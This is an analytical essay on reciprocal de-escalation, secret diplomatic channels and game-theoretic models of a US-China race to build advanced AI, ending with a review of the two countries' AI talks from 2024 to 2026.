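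One state announces a small conciliatory step, says that it is part of a deliberate policy and invites its rival to respond however it chooses. It then carries out the step whether or not the rival has agreed. If the rival responds, the next step is larger. If not, the state keeps making small gestures for a long time, in different fields and parts of the world. Osgood thought the process "more like courtship than marriage" (quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, 1987).

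Suppose both states are currently arming, and each step puts a tenth of the arming table's payoffs at stake. If A shows restraint, it gets 0.3 instead of 0.1 if B responds, and nothing if B does not. On its own, the step is worth taking if A thinks the chance that B will respond is more than one third. Making the step smaller reduces what A can lose but doesn't change this threshold, and ten unanswered small steps lose A as much as one large one. B also needs a reason to respond, and in a prisoner's dilemma only the prospect of further steps can provide it.

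Admirers of the method usually cite the events of 1963. In a speech at American University on 10 June, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did too. The Clinton St. Quarterly says that Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers five days later. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) also describes matching cuts in defence budgets, nuclear material production and troops in central Europe, and says the halt in testing led directly to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

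Some of the credit is undeserved, because the Quarterly's list of results includes the hotline, a proposal Moscow had accepted about two months before the speech. It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center says he knew the book, but Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT until recently and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. Bidgood found the book listed in Kennedy's papers, where one copy came from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, but that doesn't show that the president read it.

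The exchange of gestures had slowed by the autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, thought the method had worked better than Washington wanted. The Soviet Union had begun making offers of its own, West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching.

Another objection to GRIT, which Bidgood cites from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, is that a rival who was trustworthy over small matters may not remain so when it has more to gain by cheating. Osgood also wanted first steps that did not endanger the state making them, but by the logic of Kydd's theory of reassurance, such steps may risk too little to convince anyone. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, advise governments that want a response to choose measures that require sacrifice and are difficult to reverse.

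### Gorbachev's unanswered halt to testing

A rival can easily dismiss a unilateral step, as Mikhail Gorbachev found in 1985. He announced in July that the Soviet Union would stop nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He kept extending the halt, which lasted about 19 months, but the United States carried out more than 20 tests in that time.

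The Reagan administration had several reasons for not responding. It was modernising its nuclear forces, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests and wanted to stop the United States from catching up. Some officials suspected that the offer was really aimed at his planned missile defence system, and a Soviet document from the following year suggests that this was at least part of the motive. Gorbachev had also sent his private letter only a day before the public announcement, which made the offer look like propaganda.

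Past experience also counted against him. In 1958 the nuclear powers had stopped testing without a treaty. Schelling, writing in 1960, regarded this as real arms control, because it came from no written document and each side probably held back because it expected the other to. In 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing. The failure of an informal limit can do damage long afterward. Bidgood and Revill quote Jack Matlock, a later American ambassador to Moscow, recalling that officials were determined "never to be taken in again".

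Gorbachev's halt helped to revive talks on testing, and in 1988, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing, scientists from both countries measured explosions at each other's test sites.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991

Six years later, reciprocal steps led to very large cuts, mostly in tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are intended for use on the battlefield or at sea. President George H. W. Bush announced his measures on television on 27 September 1991, and Gorbachev announced his on 5 October.

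| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, missile warheads and mines; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines; destroy many and store the rest | Remove them from surface ships and multipurpose submarines; destroy some and store the rest |
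| Long-range forces | Take all strategic bombers off alert, and the missiles due for elimination under START | Take heavy bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers | Halt a small mobile missile and a modified short-range missile for bombers |
| Testing | No measure | Stop for one year |

Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, announced further measures in January 1992. Koch, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, notes that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, faster than at any other time. Sokov and Potter credit the initiatives with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons from the two arsenals, most of which the two countries then dismantled. NTI puts the number withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000. The estimates differ by thousands because the two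 presidents promised to eliminate whole categories or shares of their weapons but never said how many they had.

Without a starting figure, nobody outside Russia could work out from its later reports how many weapons it had left. In 2004 Russia said it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent. That would leave 5,500 if it had begun with 22,000, the unofficial estimate that Sokov and Potter consider authoritative, or 3,750 if it had begun with 15,000. NATO and Russia exchanged some percentages from 1997, but this stopped after the war in Kosovo in 1999.

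The Americans and Russians also disagreed about what they had promised. Both had said they would put certain warheads in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean sites far from the ships and aircraft that could carry the warheads. The Russians meant any store run by the defence ministry department responsible for nuclear warheads, including some at naval bases. In 2007 the head of that department said Russia could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary. A few hours of negotiation might have exposed the misunderstanding at the start. Carnegie Endowment (2000) suggested that common guidelines on storage, and visits to each other's ships, would have strengthened such measures without turning them into a treaty.

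The promises were also easy to disown. Late in 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by them, and its foreign ministry called them a gesture of goodwill. Even so, Russia seems to have continued its cuts and finished them two or three years later. The United States had finished in 2003. In 2018 Russia said the initiatives remained fully relevant.

The initiatives involved more contact than the word "unilateral" implies. On the morning of Bush's speech, an American diplomat in Moscow briefed Gorbachev and apparently left a written summary. Bush then telephoned to discuss the plan, and Gorbachev called him before making his own announcement. The two governments had signed START two months before Bush's speech, after about a decade of negotiation. According to the National Security Archive (2016), Bush's measures took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years before. Gorbachev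 also proposed negotiating a binding treaty on tactical weapons that each side could verify, but the United States was not prepared to negotiate one.

It is difficult to say how far each side was responding to the other. Bush intended to go ahead whatever Moscow did. He wanted to save money, and after the failed coup of August 1991 he worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. The American navy was already interested in getting rid of some of the weapons. Soviet officials shared the worry about control, having foiled an attempt by an armed group in Azerbaijan to seize nuclear weapons, and their economy was collapsing. If both governments wanted to get rid of the weapons anyway, the initiatives were partly what Keohane calls harmony. Fuhrmann and Early, in *Following START*, conclude that a full explanation of the initiatives must include Bush's willingness to take risks, so another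 president in the same position might not have made them.

A rival may doubt a unilateral step taken without preparation, even a sincere one. In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, apparently without prior exchange with Moscow. The United States destroyed its stocks, published material about its research and let a Soviet minister visit a converted laboratory. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews suggesting that the Soviet military would not have believed the assurances. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 but secretly built up a very large biological weapons programme.

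Governments still use the method. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier, leaving what the Atlantic Council (2026) calls "a hollow shell". Russia offered to stay within the treaty's limits for at least another year. In a contribution to Bidgood and Revill's report, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich wrote in March 2026 that this still seemed to be happening to some extent. Without inspections, outsiders may not be able to judge this more precisely.

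### Why a state might believe a go-between

Two governments that will not meet can pass messages through a third, but this helps only if each believes the mediator. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd 2003) argues that a state should trust a warning about its opponent more if the mediator is on the state's side.

Suppose A holds territory worth 100 that B also claims. A can keep all of it, or offer a compromise and keep 60. If B is resolute, it will fight unless A compromises, and a war is worth 40 to A. If B is irresolute, it will accept either outcome. A thinks the two are equally likely, so keeping everything is worth 70 on average. A therefore takes the risk, and war follows half the time.

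A mediator who knows which kind of state B is, but cares only about preventing war, will say that B is resolute whether or not this is true, because A might then compromise. A can work this out, so it ignores the warning. If the mediator instead shares some of A's wish for the territory, it wants A to keep everything when B is irresolute, and will tell A that B is irresolute. A can therefore believe this mediator when it warns that B will fight. A compromises when it needs to, its average payoff rises to 80, and there is no war.

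The mediator needs its own source of information for this to work. If it only repeats what B says, B will bluff to the mediator just as it would have bluffed to A. Kydd suggests that states such as the United States and Russia can use their own intelligence services.

He compares two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, tried to persuade Argentina's military rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and General Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that NATO was ready to invade over Kosovo. Russia was friendly with Serbia, and Milošević gave way.

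The comparison is imperfect because NATO had been bombing Serbia for more than two months by then, so Milošević had better evidence of its determination than Galtieri had of Britain's. Chernomyrdin also came with the president of Finland, Martti Ahtisaari, who represented the European Union and was not friendly to Serbia.

When a risk is shared, a mediator usually has to persuade each side that the other will keep its word, and a friend's warning that the enemy will fight does not do this. Kydd (2006) argues in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* that a mediator biased towards one side cannot do it, and neither can one that only wants the two to cooperate. In a single meeting, a mediator can build trust only if it cares about the issue, holds a moderate position on it and does not expect to lose too much from conflict. Few governments would meet all three conditions in a dispute between great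 powers. A mediator can have other reasons to be honest, however. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democratic governments make more credible mediators because their press is more likely to expose a deception and their voters are more likely to punish it.

### Pakistan's secret channel between Washington and Beijing

Pakistan carried messages between the United States and China before Nixon's visit to Beijing, and the American records are now largely public. In October 1970 Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell Chinese leaders that he wanted better relations. In December Pakistan's ambassador brought Henry Kissinger a reply from the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, who said that for the first time a proposal had come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". The White House answered on paper without a letterhead. In July 1971 Kissinger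 pretended to fall ill on a trip to Pakistan, flew secretly to Beijing and talked with Zhou for two days. Nixon announced the visit on 15 July.

Secrecy protected the American and Chinese governments from critics at home and from allies who would have objected. It also removed the public reward that opponents of talks complain about. But Zhou would still see the approach, so if Nixon had feared looking weak to him, a secret message would have been no better than an open one.

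The messages sent through the channel mainly settled who would come, when, and whether Taiwan would be on the agenda. The two governments had to meet to discuss anything of substance. The secrecy also meant that Japan, a close American ally, learned of the new policy only minutes before the public did. From March 1971 Yahya's army was killing large numbers of civilians in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and the White House said little in public. Historians disagree about how much the channel explains this silence, but depending on Yahya as a messenger clearly made it harder to criticise him. A secret assurance is also easier to break than a public one, because nobody else knows it exists.

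### Cooperation without any contact

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, proposed a way to cooperate without exchanging messages. In 1983 he argued in *Scientific American* that two players who reason in exactly the same way will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. They will either both cooperate or both defect, and since both do better if they cooperate, each should cooperate. Most game theorists reply that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so each still gains by defecting whatever the other has decided. Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty acquaintances, whom he had picked partly for their cleverness and told the same thing. Each made a single choice that counted against all the others. In each pairing, two cooperators won $3 each, two defectors won $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator won $5 while the cooperator won nothing. If all had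 cooperated, each would have won $57. Fourteen defected and won $43 each, and the six who cooperated won $15 each. Two governments have different institutions, information and aims, and neither can see the arguments between officials through which the other reaches its decisions. To be confident that its rival reasons as it does, a government would need to know a great deal about how the rival makes decisions, and refusing contact makes that harder to learn.

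## Which game fits competition over advanced AI

In the arming tables, a weapon threatens only the other side, but advanced AI may also endanger the state that builds it. The size of that shared risk determines which game the two states are playing, and therefore whether talking can help them.

### Subtracting a shared loss

Racing to build advanced AI can take the place of arming in the original prisoner's dilemma. Each state expects a loss of *a* if only one of them races and *b* if both do.

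| | B refrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 3, 3 | −*a*, 5 − *a* |
| **A races** | 5 − *a*, −*a* | 1 − *b*, 1 − *b* |

If B refrains, A does better by racing only when *a* is less than 2. If B races, A does better by racing only when *b* is less than *a* + 1. The table below applies these two tests to four pairs of losses.

| *a* | *b* | A's payoffs if B refrains | A's payoffs if B races | Game |
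|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Refrain 3, race 4 | Refrain −1, race 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3 | 3 | Refrain 3, race 2 | Refrain −3, race −2 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 3 | Refrain 3, race 4 | Refrain −1, race −2 | Chicken |
| 3 | 5 | Refrain 3, race 2 | Refrain −3, race −4 | Restraint is dominant |

The loss from two racers may be larger than from one, because two hurried projects give two chances of an accident. But if only the first finished system matters and every racer takes the same risk, *a* and *b* are equal.

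These are expected losses, so they depend on what each government believes. A loss of 3 could represent a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 30. A government that puts the chance at 3 per cent expects to lose only 0.9, so it faces a prisoner's dilemma even if it agrees that the catastrophe would be that bad.

The value of talk depends on the same beliefs. A promise of restraint may work in the stag hunt, but it is useless in the prisoner's dilemma and unnecessary when restraint is the dominant strategy. Suppose both states expect the same loss *L* whether one or both race. A should then refrain if its confidence that B will refrain is above 1/(*L* − 1), so each state needs less reassurance when both think racing is more dangerous. The threshold is one half when *L* is 3, one quarter when *L* is 5 and one tenth when *L* is 11.

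The two states may disagree about the danger, however. If A expects a loss of 3 and B expects a loss of 1, B will race whatever A does, and if A knows this, it will race too. A's promises can't prevent this, because B will race unless it changes its mind about the danger.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

A description in words seldom settles which game applies. "Two countries are racing to build a dangerous technology", for example, fits every row of the table above. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) used a language model to match 1,612 catalogued AI risks to six standard games. The model classed 604 of them as involving strategic interaction between several actors, and matched each of those to about three games on average. The model was told to list every plausible match, which inflates the average, but the descriptions are still ambiguous.

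People who think a race is unavoidable usually model it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes one between states over safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) The cost of having AI do a task keeps falling, while people can check the results only at human speed. Whoever deploys unchecked systems keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else, so each state cuts back on checking to protect its power relative to its rivals.

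Relative power matters because a loss that falls equally on both states leaves the gap between them unchanged. Suppose A judges each outcome by its own payoff minus half of B's. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 to A and racing alone is worth 5 − *a*/2, so A is tempted to race unless *a* is above 7. If A counted only its own payoff, the threshold would be 2. A state that cared only about the gap would race however large the shared loss. A government might plausibly reason this way about a costly accident, but it makes little sense to do so about human extinction, which would leave neither state to hold an advantage.

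Timing can have a similar effect. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that governments may see falling behind as a certain and immediate disaster, and the catastrophe as something that might happen later. If a government discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, an expected loss of 3 in ten years counts as about 1 today, which is enough to turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

The writer Hunter Ash, quoted in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them and still strike back if attacked, whereas a country that has held off from building advanced AI has nothing to strike back with once its rival succeeds. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

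The essay shows that the level of risk at which racing stops being worthwhile depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, and let the status quo be worth 0. If winning is worth 1 and catastrophe −*D*, racing against a restrained rival is worth (1 − *q*) − *qD*, which is worse than the status quo when *q* is above 1/(1 + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent, as Ash says, if catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

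The formula does not include the harm of losing the race, so fear of defeat cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. It does mean that a state needs more trust in its rival. Suppose *D* is 9, *q* is 20 per cent, and each state has an even chance of winning if both race. If defeat is worth −1, a state should refrain when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If defeat is as bad as the catastrophe, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. Ash's worry is therefore a good reason to want verification, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible.

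### Katzke and Futerman's trust problem

The case for racing assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the other state finished building superintelligence. Superintelligence could provide a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country as well as its enemies, which would defeat the purpose of racing to protect democracy.

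They conclude that, with these dangers included in the payoffs, states face a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for refraining while the rival races. A state with those payoffs should refrain if it is more than one-ninth sure that its rival will, so even rather poor verification would be enough.

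In another of their examples, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, with results Washington considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would build. By the same arithmetic, it would hold back if it came to think the chance of China building was below 10 per cent. Providing that much assurance through verification is much harder than providing one-ninth confidence in the rival, and it is harder still if the government thinks its engineers can keep the risk of losing control to 2 per cent.

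The argument also depends on whose interests count. Katzke and Futerman treat concentrated power as a loss to the state that wins, but a leader who expected to hold that power might count it as a gain. They also assume that states want security above all and have no wish to dominate.

Each government also has to believe that the other might refrain. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They warn that talk of a race could still start one, which is a reasonable fear in a stag hunt.

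### RAND's two games

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both games from a single formula. Two countries each develop AGI, either at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one hurries, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than one half, of coming first. If either hurries, both lose *c*.

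A country raises its expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) if it hurries while its rival does not. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain exceeds the shared loss, *c*, and in a stag hunt if it is less than *c*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at one quarter, the gain is 2, so the game becomes a stag hunt when *c* rises above 2.

Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic here, but this follows from their assumption, which they list as a limitation, that one country hurrying causes the whole loss. Under that assumption, a country gains no safety from caution once its rival has hurried. If a second country hurrying raised the loss from 1 to 4 in the example just given, each would prefer to slow down when the other sped up, which would make the game chicken. A state might then try to look committed to racing so that its rival gives way, and states could use communication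 to threaten as easily as to reassure.

They also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives. Suppose the shared loss is 1, which makes a single choice a prisoner's dilemma, and the pace of work doesn't affect earnings before AGI arrives. With the payoffs above, their equations imply that grim trigger, the threat to retaliate permanently, can sustain restraint as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below one half. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

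*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes countries that race despite expecting to lose by it, because they expect to lose more by coming second. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. This objection holds only for the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt row of the loss table, states can also end up in such a race, where both get −2 and either would get −3 by stopping alone. But a pause could succeed there without changing any payoffs, because each state would rather refrain if it trusted the other to do so.

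### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A third position relies on deterrence rather than trust or a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, any state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start with covert interference or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres.

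In the original prisoner's dilemma, such a threat lowers the payoff for racing alone. Suppose successful sabotage leaves the racer with 1 instead of 5. If sabotage succeeds half the time, racing alone is worth 3 on average, the same as mutual restraint. If it succeeds only a quarter of the time, racing alone is worth 4, and the threat doesn't deter it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side seeing enough of the other's work and having enough ability to sabotage it.

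That ability may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects become well defended against cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile strikes will be left, which would be dangerously unstable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat already lacks credibility because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research, but they add that either might take the risk if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

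Sabotage can also be part of the race. In the simplest model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the two countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeating the game and allowing pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control.

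A threat cannot deter a state that doesn't know what would trigger it. It is unclear whether an aggressive bid would begin with a very large training run, with AI systems that take over AI research, or with a secret data centre. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its abilities can only be measured imprecisely. The total ban on gas in the Second World War was an obvious line that needed no negotiation, but no line in AI development is as obvious. MAIM therefore seems to need communication about red lines, even between governments that don't want to cooperate further.

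Covert sabotage makes this harder. A state whose training run fails may not know that it was attacked, and then it learns nothing about the line it crossed. It could also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. The rival could deny responsibility through a crisis channel, but a saboteur would deny it too.

### Four worlds in Roussel's model

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to find where one game becomes another. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A pause removes all risk. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Four other quantities determine what the states should do.

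| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | How far the leading state is ahead | 0 for level rivals, with no upper limit |
| *W* | How much better it is to win than to lose | 0 for no difference, 1 for winner takes all |
| *C* | How bad a catastrophe is, compared with a safe win worth 1 | Any size, including above 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence | Near 0, the stronger state almost always wins |

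A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses effectively adds 0.15 to its position. If the two states were level and σ is 0.1, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50 per cent to 81.8 per cent.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two evenly matched states, each expects 0.5 if both pause. A state that races alone expects 0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6. Above that value, a state that trusts its rival to pause should pause too. If the rival races, a state expects 0.182 − 0.123*C* from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15*C* from racing, so pausing is better only when *C* is above about 8.9.

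Roussel and colleagues name four worlds. In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind it races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. The next table applies their formulas to evenly matched rivals and to rivals where one state leads by 0.2. That leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both paused or both raced.

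| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Level rivals | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption |
| 3 | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Reassurance can change the outcome only in the Trust world, which no longer exists when one state has a lead of 0.2. The leader is then so likely to win that it would pause alone once *C* is above 1.4. The other state keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those two values, the other state already knows that the leader will pause, so a promise to pause would not change its decision.

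An offer to share the benefits might work better. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the trailing state pauses once *C* is above 2.2, so the game when *C* is 3 changes from Subversion to Safe Harmony. The leader would have to make the offer credible before it won, and Patell and Guest's escrow proposals are meant to solve that commitment problem.

A smaller prize for the winner also favours a pause between evenly matched rivals. With *W* at 0.7, their two thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater technical uncertainty has a similar effect, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

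### How much depends on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent risk on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Median forecasts of extinction are often around 5 per cent. None of these figures measures the extra risk from racing, so 15 per cent is a judgement informed by the surveys.

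The same number also sets how much speed a racer gains. In the model, a state that takes a third of the risk gains a third of the speed. If a racer could get the full advantage at a risk of only 5 per cent, the lower threshold for evenly matched rivals would rise from 1.6 to 6.8. A government that believes it can race at little risk would therefore keep racing even when the harm from a catastrophe would be large enough to make a more worried government pause.

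The word "pause" is also misleading, because when both states pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence safely and wins. Under a true moratorium, nobody would build it, so a state that broke the moratorium and raced alone would be certain to come first. If each state valued the moratorium at 0.5, the lower threshold would be about 2.3 instead of 1.6. States that expected great benefits from safe superintelligence might value a moratorium at less than 0.5, which would raise the threshold further.

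Restricting the choice to racing or pausing leaves out the policy most governments say they want, which is to continue with more attention to safety. Roussel and colleagues think this could be the best choice in a narrow range of conditions. They expect more than two competitors to shrink the range in which a pause is stable. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though a president facing an election every four years may care less about a distant catastrophe than the country does. They assume the race ends when one state succeeds, but the loser might continue and cause its own disaster. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes in a comment that this last possibility could make restraint dominant, because a second racer then adds to the danger, as in the bottom row of the loss table.

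Extinction would presumably be more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so a government that accepted the model and the 15 per cent risk should pause whatever its rival did. Since neither country has paused, their governments must either think the risk is much lower or give it less weight. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. But most of this evidence shows what researchers and the public think, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

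### The danger of knowing a rival's progress

*Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, was the first formal model of this kind of race. In the model, competing teams choose how much to spend on safety, and caution slows them down. According to Roussel and colleagues, the paper showed that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a disaster more likely, because teams then skimp on safety.

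Roussel and colleagues' formulas show how this can happen. Suppose *C* is 3, the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. One state is ahead by 0.2, but each thinks it is equally likely to be leading or trailing. Each then does best to pause, whatever the other does. If both learn which is ahead, the trailing state sees that it will probably lose a safe contest and starts to race. The risk of catastrophe rises from zero to nearly 6 per cent, although neither state's abilities or aims have changed.

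Information can also reduce the danger. Let *C* be 1, and suppose both states wrongly believe that they are level. Both race, and the risk is 15 per cent. If they discover that one is ahead by 0.4, the leader can pause because the other state, which keeps racing, has less than an 8 per cent chance of winning. The risk then falls to about 1 per cent.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied the question in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). Abraham and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that changing what competitors know can promote cooperation, and Roussel and colleagues cite it for the point that close races are especially dangerous. The effect of sharing information therefore depends on what it reveals, and a government may not be able to predict that before seeing the other side's figures.

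Each side needs to know whether the other is complying, but an inspection that also shows how far ahead the other is may give the trailing side a reason to cheat. This is another reason to use checks that reveal only whether a state has kept the rules. Similarly, states could use a crisis channel to warn each other about accidents without reporting new capabilities.

### Doubt about the rival and doubt about the danger

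Baliga and Sjöström found that cheap talk can help when each state is unsure what its rival wants, but Acharya and Ramsay found cases in which it cannot help when both are unsure about their shared situation. Competition over AI involves both kinds of doubt. A government may not know how much its rival wants to dominate or how far it would go to avoid a catastrophe. Neither government knows how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe, and each has its own evidence. None of these authors applied their results to AI risk, so what follows is an inference from their models.

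Uncertainty about how dangerous AI is resembles the uncertainty in Acharya and Ramsay's model. The game is a stag hunt if the expected loss is high enough and a prisoner's dilemma if it is low. Aumann's objection to promises then applies to warnings too, because a government that thinks the danger is small and plans to race will call AI terrifying as readily as one that is sincerely frightened. This may be why each side can easily dismiss the other's warnings as a trick to slow it down.

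Evidence differs from a promise because the rival can check it. If one government publishes a test in which an AI system escapes its controls, the other can repeat the test on its own systems. Such a message is not cheap talk, and it can change beliefs that a promise could not. Some evidence might help a competitor build better AI, so a government would have to choose what to release.

Advice on preventing accidents is also more believable than a general warning. As Rendall and colleagues point out, no state gains when a rival loses control of superintelligence, so all have a reason to share ways of keeping it under control. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that deliberately gave bad advice might itself suffer the resulting disaster.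 But it could still recommend needlessly slow and expensive precautions, so the recipient would want to test them.

Effective shared safety methods could leave both states worse off by making racing more tempting. Suppose the methods cut the expected loss from racing from 3 to 1, whether one state races or both do. Two states that were already racing would each get 0 instead of −2. But two states that had been holding back would now be in a prisoner's dilemma, and if both raced, each one's payoff would fall from 3 to 0.

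## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2024 to 2026

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. The US treasury secretary had also reported an understanding that people should take part in military decisions. None of these agreements limits what either country may build.

### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 the two governments recognised a need for formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

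One reason was the makeup of the delegations. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that the meeting focused on military uses of AI, but that the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* notes that the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

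The two governments also wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw it mainly as a way to steady relations in general, as with earlier climate talks. The United States treated it as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. If so, simply holding the meeting gave China some of what it wanted, while the United States needed answers about particular systems and dangers, which diplomats were poorly placed to give.

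The two governments' public statements afterwards had little in common. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The two countries did not hold a second session.

### The November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Asia Society's paper, written before the talks of September 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

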